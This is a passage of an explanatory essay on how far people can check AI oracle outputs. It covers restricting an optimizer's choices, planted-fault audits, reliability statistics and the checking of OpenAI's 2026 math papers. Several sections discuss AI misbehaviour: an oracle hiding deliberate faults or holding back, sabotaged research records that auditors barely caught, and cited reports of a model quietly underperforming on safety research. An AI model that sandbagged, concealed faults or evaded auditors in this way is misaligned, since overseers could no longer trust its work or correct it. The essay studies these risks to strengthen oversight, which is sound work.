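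Another approach takes away the AI's freedom to choose its output. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, considers an oracle that is very good at finding outputs that score well on a given measure, but that may prefer outputs that also serve some purpose of its own. Let *S* be the set of all outputs good enough to use, and *D* the dangerous outputs among them. Fischer assumes that *D* is far smaller than *S*, because a dangerous output must do the job and also secretly achieve something difficult.

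People then choose a random rule that gives every possible output a number from 0 to *m* − 1, and accept only outputs numbered 0. A formula called a hash function can do this with little computation, without anyone listing the outputs. The oracle has to find a good output within this random subset, and people can quickly check its number. The chance that the subset includes any dangerous output is at most |*D*|/*m*, where |*D*| is the number of dangerous outputs. The expected number of good outputs left is |*S*|/*m*, and the chance that none is left is below *m*/|*S*|.

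Suppose a trillion outputs are good enough and a thousand are dangerous. If *m* is 10 million, the chance that any dangerous output remains is at most 1 in 10,000, and about 100,000 good-enough ones remain. If no dangerous output remains, the oracle can't choose one, however clever it is.

The method relies mainly on the assumption that dangerous outputs are rare. For example, if 2 per cent of all working microbe genomes are harmful by accident and the restriction leaves the oracle 100 random genomes to choose from, the chance that at least one is harmful is 87 per cent. The chance falls to 2 per cent if the restriction leaves only one genome. The oracle then can't select a harmful output, so any fault is accidental and people can go back to ordinary estimates of *p* and *d*.

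In the comments, Gwern objects that plans are often dangerous because of what they leave out. In his example, a team asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer and studies dozens of versions without finding anything suspicious. Every version stores its results in a database, and none mentions setting a password. Within hours, strangers find the database and copy the oracle. Fischer answers that the team could prevent this by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet, and that removing a hostile designer is still very useful even if ordinary accidents remain.

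Gwern adds that an oracle might need only one small choice, such as picking the less secure of two respectable database products. Another commenter replies that having two outputs left doesn't mean the oracle can choose the one detail that matters. But if half of all good plans use the less secure product, there is a three in four chance that at least one of two random plans will use it. Dangerous outputs are therefore common in Gwern's example, and Fischer's method gives little protection in such cases.

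Other commenters doubt that dangerous outputs are rare among plans ambitious enough to change the world, because most such plans involve technology that could also be used to seize power. One points out that an oracle can influence people by choosing which questions to answer. Fischer similarly worries that people may reduce *m* and try again if the oracle claims to have found nothing, so an oracle that was holding back could wait until the subset was large enough to include something dangerous. He suggests comparing several different oracles, but this would fail if they all held back in the same way.

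Fischer's argument is a proof from assumptions, without experimental support, and he admits it is unclear how to choose *m* in practice. The method also requires a reliable way to recognise a good output, which for the microbe would mean testing whether it digests the solvent. He calls the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an oracle.

### Experiments with planted faults

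Researchers can measure how likely reviewers are to catch a fault by planting faults and asking the reviewers to find them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, which fits Gwern's worry about what plans leave out. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the reviewers, so he made a harder one, and the score of 71 depends partly on how hard he made it.

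Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 papers. The best AI reviewer in astrophysics found 70.6 per cent of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81.1 per cent. Three of the strongest systems found between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtlest errors. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the complaints about clean papers were clearly false. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, and their best result was 71.6 per cent, according to Litvak.

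Reviewers have done worse on computer code. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave an AI auditor short programs that had passed their visible tests. Some failed further tests the auditor couldn't see. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 30 per cent of the faulty programs and 16 per cent of the correct ones. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested a widely available AI reviewer on code with known security flaws. The reviewer often missed critical flaws and commented mostly on minor matters such as style and spelling.

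Dong also tested reports of scientific results. An automatic check compared each report with its data file and the record of the calculation. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with these sources, but none of the 25 results that were wrong in the same way in all three places. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. Someone checking the oracle's drug candidate could miss a hazard in the same way if they compared the oracle's summary only with the oracle's own data.

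Nobody in these experiments chose faults because a particular reviewer would miss them. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. An expert carried out 10 new research projects honestly, then repeated them while trying to reach a wrong conclusion without getting caught. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones, which contained 33 planted faults. The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per record, could use AI systems and run their own experiments, and knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged.

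The auditors could barely tell sabotaged records from honest ones. Given one of each, they were more suspicious of the sabotaged record about 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They fully identified a fault in 17 per cent of their opportunities and partly identified one in another 9 per cent. Human auditors missed 16 of the 33 faults entirely. The best AI auditor fully identified 32 per cent, although it could not run experiments.

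In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one major fault, but none identified two other major ones. A reviewer who finds one deliberate fault in the microbe's genome should therefore reject the whole design rather than try to repair it.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested what happens when the saboteur can choose which attack to use. Before the audits, the saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch. No human or AI auditor identified even part of the fault in the two attacks it rated hardest to catch. Two attacks are a very small sample, and the auditors were no less suspicious of those records than of the others. Still, this is direct evidence that *d* can fall to near zero when a designer chooses the fault.

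A detection rate of 17 per cent would make audits much weaker. If 2 per cent of answers were audited, the chance of catching a given bad answer would fall from 1.6 to 0.34 per cent, and the chance of catching at least one of a hundred bad answers would fall from 80 to 29 per cent. Shenoy and colleagues also calculate that if only 1 per cent of records were sabotaged, about 1.6 per cent of the records their auditors flagged would be sabotaged, and the rest would be false alarms.

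These figures come from a single saboteur who already knew the honest result of each project, an advantage that an AI might lack. The auditors might also have done better with more time or experience. The gap between 17 per cent here and 70 or 80 per cent in the experiments on published papers can't be attributed to selection alone, because the reviewers and the material also differed.

### Does an oracle have any reason to conceal things?

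All of this may be unnecessary if an oracle has no goals. Such an oracle would be like a calculator, which gives wrong answers when it is faulty but never tries to fool anybody. Its faults would all be accidents, and the estimates of *p* and *d* would hold. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people who propose an oracle most often begin with this argument.

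Yudkowsky replies that an oracle needs something like a goal to decide how to think. It has to find one useful answer among an enormous number of possible ones, choose efficient methods and gather information. He argues that people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. He concludes that a powerful search process that doesn't share people's values is dangerous even if it only "wants to answer questions".

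His reply shows that an oracle must search, but not that it would hide things. Searching for the most accurate answer gives an oracle no reason to conceal a toxin. It would have a reason only if it cared about what happens after it answers, or if its training rewarded something other than accuracy. Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI", a predictor meant to have neither problem.

Wentworth's argument about training on human approval applies even if the oracle has no goals, because the training can select for hidden faults. Such faults are also selected if someone generates 10,000 microbes and keeps the few that score best on a flawed test. A person can also supply the motive by asking a goalless oracle for a harmful microbe that looks safe, then submitting the design for approval as an ordinary answer.

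The evidence from current AI systems is mixed. Shenoy and colleagues cite tests by Kirk and colleagues (2026) in which no AI model spontaneously sabotaged safety research, though some continued sabotage that the researchers had already begun. Shenoy and colleagues also cite a 2026 OpenAI report of cases where models withheld help on safety research without disclosing it. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they were presented as safety research, and much of the difference remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model had stated an intention to hold back. Both sets of tests involved AI systems doing research, so they are only indirect evidence about an oracle that answers questions.

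Researchers could get better evidence by comparing an oracle's answers when the question suggests that experts will check the answer fully with its answers when the question suggests that nobody will. They would then check both groups fully. If the faults are accidents, they should be about equally common in both groups. To have a good chance of noticing a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, researchers would need roughly 1,100 answers in each group, even with a check that found every fault. Checking all 2,200 answers at 40 hours each would take one person about 45 years.

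They could also check whether the errors lean in one direction. Accidental errors in the predicted toxicity of drugs should be too high about as often as too low, unless the method has a known bias. If most errors made the drugs look safer, especially when a light check was likely, something would be favoring errors in that direction. Records of the oracle's training would also help if they showed that developers had never rewarded it for persuading people or for passing checks that missed faults.

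A comparison of this kind works only if the oracle can't distinguish the researchers' questions from real ones. Volkswagen's cars would have passed any comparison between two laboratory tests, because they could detect both. Researchers can use thousands of real orders as test questions for brackets, but for a microbe unlike any that people have released before, the first realistic question may be the one whose answer they intend to use.

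## How much can the most thorough check establish?

In the worked example, a full check catches 98 per cent of the faults in a microbe. A figure like that needs good evidence, which is scarce even when nobody has hidden anything.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a product fails in a fraction *r* of independent trials. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, people can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

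3/*n*.

The 0.3 per cent limit in the thousand-answer test came from this rule. Researchers could use the same rule to measure how many faults the full check misses. To show that it misses fewer than 2 per cent, they would have to plant 150 faults, and the checkers would have to find every one. With one fault per microbe and 2,000 hours per check, that would take 300,000 hours, or 150 years of one person's work. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

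Aircraft makers have the same problem on a larger scale. They would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

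Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the chance of going another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one and a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. The tester must already have seen a billion failure-free hours for there to be an even chance of a billion more.

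Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one set of test data Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester starts counting again after each repair.

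Testing can establish much more when each trial is short and the product is seldom used. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check a program that receives one input a month to the same strict standard in 16 days. In their later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. An engineer could simulate a million load cycles on the bracket overnight, but if the simulation leaves out the motor's vibration, none of those cycles will test the bracket against it. A winter trial of the microbe in real soil can't be sped up.

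### What redundancy and past experience add

Engineers often make reliable systems out of less reliable parts by duplicating the parts. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, each one errs once in a million decisions, and the system fails if two err together. If the errors are independent, two programs will err together about 3 times in a trillion decisions. At one decision per second, Butler and Finelli put the chance of failure at about 1 in 100 million per hour. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour.

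In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 people each wrote a program to the same specification, and the researchers ran all the programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others, so if one programmer gets an input wrong, another probably will too. People can't establish that joint failures are rare enough just by watching for them, because even an unacceptable rate may be too low to observe. If two programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures.

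*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 landing in Taipei in June 2020. All three primary flight control computers failed almost together at touchdown, which disabled the spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 9 metres before the end of the runway. The software had completed more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of this kind. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record that long would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3 million per flight cycle.

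Using different programs instead of identical copies gives more protection, but as Ashmore and colleagues point out, it does not help if the requirement itself is wrong. If three laboratories were asked only whether the microbe digests the solvent, they could all independently confirm that it does, and none would discover what it does to earthworms.

A record of past successes also adds less confidence than people might expect. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and people knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten harmless microbes from the same oracle, the chance that the next is harmless would be 11 in 12. This assumes that the next microbe resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure resemblance for software. Combining a good record with a long test without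 failures supports a stronger claim than either alone, though they think not dramatically stronger.

Prior knowledge helps a great deal with the bracket. A steel arm that holds 4,000 newtons will also hold 2,000, so one test at double the load can replace a long series at the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress. Genomes are more like software in this respect, since changing one letter of DNA can disable a gene.

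### Spot checks of long answers

An oracle's answer may be a report with dozens of claims, too many for anyone to check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a reader learns when a random sample of the claims passes. In their main example, half of all reports are sound and the other half contain exactly two false claims. If the reviewer checks *b* of *n* claims and never misjudges one, a bad report passes with probability

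(*n* − *b*)(*n* − *b* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

| Claims in the report | Claims checked | Chance that a bad report passes | Chance that a report that passes is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 22% | 82% |
| 80 | 5 | 88% | 53% |
| 80 | 40 | 25% | 80% |
| 80 | 53 | 11% | 90% |

Five checks are enough to reach 80 per cent confidence in a report of 10 claims, but a report of 80 claims needs 40. Adding true claims to a bad report therefore makes it more likely to pass and the pass less informative. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed this with thousands of artificial reports assembled from claims already known to be true or false. Their experiment kept the model's assumptions, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not how real AI reports behave. When the number of false claims grew with the length of the report, confidence after five checks fell only from about 82 to 76 per cent.

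When an AI is more reliable, the reader starts out more confident, but checking a small sample of claims still adds little confidence. If 2 per cent of 80-claim reports are bad, checking five claims and finding no errors lowers the chance that a report is bad to about 1.8 per cent. Checking 40 and finding no errors lowers it to about 0.5 per cent.

Random sampling also treats every claim as equally important. In a report on the microbe, a wrong growth rate might waste a week, while a wrong claim about toxins might lead to a poisoned river. The reviewer should check every claim that the release depends on and sample only the rest. Bańka and Chudziak also suggest limiting the length of the output. If the oracle had to state the safety case in ten claims, the case would be easier to check.

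### When the safety argument may be wrong

Nobody can release the microbe a million times to see how often it causes harm, so its developer will have to rely partly on an argument. The argument might be that the microbe needs a nutrient that soil doesn't contain, that losing this need would take several rare mutations, and that the chance of disaster is therefore one in a billion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of disaster only if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

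P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the developer's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the developer's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total.

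The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

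"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about the heat from radioactive decay. If an AI calculates whether a bracket can hold a motor, leaving out the motor's vibration would be an error of model, and using the wrong units would be an error of calculation.

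For the microbe, suppose the chance of a serious error is 1 in 1,000 in the genetics, 1 in 50 in the description of the soil and 1 in 1,000 in the arithmetic. The chance of at least one such error is about 2.2 per cent. Checking the arithmetic perfectly would lower it only to about 2.1 per cent, so the checkers should spend most of their time on the soil description.

#### The particle colliders

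Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to two machines that smash particles together at very high energy, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Some people feared that a collision might produce a form of matter that converts everything it touches, or a black hole that consumes the Earth. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused a vast number of similar collisions throughout the history of the universe, and the Moon and stars are still there.

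A key analysis in the New York collider's safety report put the risk from converting matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the 2 in a billion limit it calculated.

The argument did contain a flaw, but it could be fixed. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can observe only a history in which their own planet survived. The Earth's survival would look the same to them whether such disasters were impossible or they had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence on when planets formed, and estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

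Physicists made a stronger case for the safety of the Geneva collider by using several arguments, each covering cases in which the previous one fails. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

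One of those physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a number applies only if the physics is right. People can learn almost nothing from it about the total risk, because nobody can be that sure of the physics.

Ord and colleagues calculated how small the second term must be for the total to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill 6.5 billion people, the term must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They had seen no argument for a figure that low and called for more analysis before the collider started.

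The collider started anyway and has done no such harm. But by the 3/*n* rule, ten years without harm would show only that the annual risk is below 30 per cent, and Tegmark and Bostrom's point weakens even that conclusion. The case for the collider's safety still depends mainly on the evidence from cosmic rays.

#### How far this reasoning goes

The weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety report doesn't make black holes likely, so this probability might also be one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. They reply that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any other estimate will be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total.

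The same reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, they argue, even though nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way it could, and keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. With the microbe, people can describe several ways it might do damage.

The microbe also has a natural estimate for the chance of disaster if its safety argument is flawed, which is the 2 per cent fault rate assumed for such designs before anyone offers an argument. With a loss of 100 million hours and a benefit of 50,000, release is worthwhile only if the chance that the argument is flawed is below about 2.5 per cent. The earlier cap of a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster lowers that limit to 0.5 per cent. Checkers can at least investigate probabilities of that size, unlike one in a billion.

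Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, looking for separate arguments, and pitting a team that tries to demonstrate the danger against one that assesses it neutrally. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one in a million cases. But if both depend on the same description of the soil, an error in that description could undermine both.

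### What a formal proof leaves out

Formal proofs have limits too, even though a computer can check every step. Littlewood and Strigini agree that better tools can greatly reduce errors inside proofs. The larger problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself.

Suppose engineers prove that the program controlling the microbe's tank never opens the drain until the heater has been on for an hour. Even if the proof is flawless, live bacteria can still escape. In the formal description, "on" means only that the program sent a command, so the proof holds even if the heater is broken and the tank never gets hot. The bacteria might also escape through an air vent that the proven statement doesn't cover.

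Such a gap can go unnoticed for years. Binary search is a standard method of finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking in the middle. Ord and colleagues recount that the version in Java's standard library contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it. Jon Bentley, a computer scientist, had published a proof that essentially the same program was correct. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. That always works in mathematics, but in a list of more than about a billion items the sum could exceed the largest number the computer could store in the space allotted.

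In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, people can't quantify how much confidence a proof should add.

For physical designs, the hardest part of a formal proof is stating what to prove. A computer can prove that a microbe's genome contains none of 5,000 listed toxin genes. But nobody knows how to write "harmless in a river" as a formal property of four million letters of DNA, so the proof would not cover the most important hazard.

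### People who check for rare faults

Someone still has to read the report, watch the test or decide what to prove. People do this worse when faults are rare, partly because attention declines during a long watch for something that seldom happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises a model by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which careful checking takes effort and the AI rarely fails. In this model, the more reliable the AI becomes, the more an employer has to pay to keep people checking properly. A firm may then prefer to accept occasional failures, or even to use a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

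At the rates assumed earlier for the bracket, a careful reader doing light checks finds one faulty drawing every 167 hours. An employer who paid only for faults found would have to offer at least 167 hours' wages for each. If the oracle improved and the share of faulty drawings fell from 2 to 0.2 per cent, that minimum would rise to 1,667 hours' wages. A reader on a fixed salary who approved everything unread would then be right 99.8 per cent of the time, and the employer would have trouble noticing.

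*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Employers can avoid this by planting faults. If 1 drawing in 20 contains a planted fault, a careful reader finds one about every 67 hours, however good the oracle is, and the employer can see who is reading. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. But planting faults works better for brackets than for microbes, because nobody can prepare a realistic set of faults for an organism that only a few people understand.

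Checkers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from the AI's failures and forget when they merely accept its output. To keep their skill constant, they must do a share of the cases themselves equal to

*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures and *γ* is how fast they forget. If *φ* is ten times *γ*, the share is 50 per cent when the AI fails in 10 per cent of cases and 91 per cent when it fails in 1 per cent. The model's estimate for radiologists is also above 90 per cent. The share falls if checking a correct answer teaches people something too, which is likely when they do it properly. None of these models measures how much checking declines in practice, though all of them predict that it will be weakest when an oracle has a long good record.

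### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI checkers don't get bored, and they can examine every answer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI catches 60 per cent, 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, will get past both. This assumes that they err independently. If the AI catches only hazards the person would have caught anyway, 20 per cent will still get through.

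In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a vote among five checkers works as their errors become more alike. The main experiment was artificial, using 512 items with known right answers and errors that the researchers added. When each checker was wrong 35 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote raised accuracy from about 66 to 77 per cent. The gain shrank as the researchers made the errors depend more on a common cause, and disappeared when all five checkers made the same errors. When each checker was wrong 65 per cent of the time, voting made the result worse because the majority was usually wrong.

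Hu and colleagues also measured how much the errors of different AI checkers overlapped. The overlap was 0.78 for repeated runs of one model, 0.54 for variants from the same family and 0.32 for models from different families. Adding a checker from a different family was about seven times as informative as running the same model again. Some of their other measures of association rise as the overlap falls, which is hard to reconcile, so these figures need confirmation. The ordering is still plausible, and even models from different families shared many errors.

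In the microbe case, shared errors limit how much extra checks can reduce the risk. One full check leaves a residual risk of 40,000 hours, and a second check that missed faults independently would reduce this to 800. But if no current method can detect a tenth of the missed faults, two checks would leave about 4,600 hours, and more checks of the same kind could not bring the risk below 4,000. After the second check, the next 2,000 hours would be better spent on developing a new kind of test than on a third check of the same kind.

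### When the experiment is the irreversible act

Sometimes the only test that would settle whether an action is safe is the action itself. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues recount that the designers' model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The explosion that revealed this error also spread fallout to parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

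Biologists face a more extreme case with mirror-image bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and making one would probably take at least another decade.

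In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape much of the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either. It might still find food, because although most nutrients have the wrong handedness for it, some, such as glycerol, have none, and certain bacteria can live on them. Unlike the particle collisions, mirror bacteria are not known to have occurred in nature.

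Researchers can test parts of the question safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins, which can't reproduce. But someone would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to find out whether it would spread through soil or animals, and a single escape might be permanent. Nobody has tested the argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous, and some biologists think it is too early for restrictions.

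The 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such cells themselves, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be dangerous. They also asked funders not to support work towards creating them, but did not oppose research on mirror-image molecules. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Neither group's recommendations are legally binding.

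If an oracle supplied the design for a mirror bacterium, the top tier as described so far would be unsuitable, because it includes making and testing what was designed, and making the bacterium would create the hazard. Checkers would have to examine only the written design and the separate molecules, and the developer would have to refrain from making the organism.

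## What happens where AI answers already outrun their checkers?

Few AI answers are as dangerous as the design for a mirror bacterium, but people can also fall behind in checking less dangerous ones. This has already happened in mathematics, where a wrong proof seldom hurts anybody, and in software, where a mistake can leak people's data. In laboratory science, AI systems propose far more molecules than chemists can make.

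### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an AI model it had not released. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by OpenAI, reports that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Mathematicians usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

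OpenAI had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, but its announcement gives no count. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. That is about 156 of the 372, which leaves about 216 for people to read. If an expert needed 100 hours for each, the reading would take 21,600 hours, or nearly 11 years of one person's work.

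Few people can do that reading, because each paper needs a specialist. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Another mathematician found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

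Some of the papers are also hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the release and got the answer that at least one of the best-known results was a serious hallucination. That answer could also be wrong, so a person would still have to check the result.

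### What went wrong, and how much is still unknown

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying which papers depended on which. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for new mathematics.

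Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that experts detected the error. If an internal audit found them, OpenAI finished checking after it published. A company representative said that about half the results were published without full verification.

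At the end of November, Infobae still gave three withdrawals and about 42 per cent formalised, though these may be the October counts. Three papers out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because nobody has read most of the others closely. In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, a test of ten research-level problems set by mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. It had been confident about another that experts then judged wrong. The October model is probably much better, but the earlier test shows that an AI developer's confidence in a proof can be misplaced.

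Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, and a reader needs both numbers to judge how likely a published proof is to be correct. Suppose the model solved 300 problems and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. Then 74 of the 374 proofs, or about one in five, would be wrong. If OpenAI had posed only 400 problems and the model had solved the same 300, a 2 per cent rate on the rest would have produced two wrong proofs out of 302.

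The published number is also not a plain success rate. International Business Times reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the number may leave out solved problems that the company considered too minor.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Specialists could then have started with about 156 results whose logic a computer had already checked, and OpenAI could have released others as it formalised them. But a correct proof might be delayed for a long time if it was hard to formalise, and other mathematicians could not use unreleased manuscripts or find mistakes in them.

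### What people still have to check after Lean

As with any formal proof, someone has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended one. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results. The amount of work this takes varies. One paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A specialist can compare those nine lines with the intended claim far faster than they could read the proof.

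The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean version and reported online on 6 October that the code does not match the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs.

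The theorem may therefore be correct even if the paper contains errors. A reader who needs only the final result can rely on the code, provided it states the theorem correctly. But the computer may never have checked the paper's intermediate steps, so a reader who borrows one has no such assurance.

Five physicists faced a larger version of this task when OpenAI asked them to assess a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October, and the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages and the Lean code to about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the code corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to understand the written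 proof fully.

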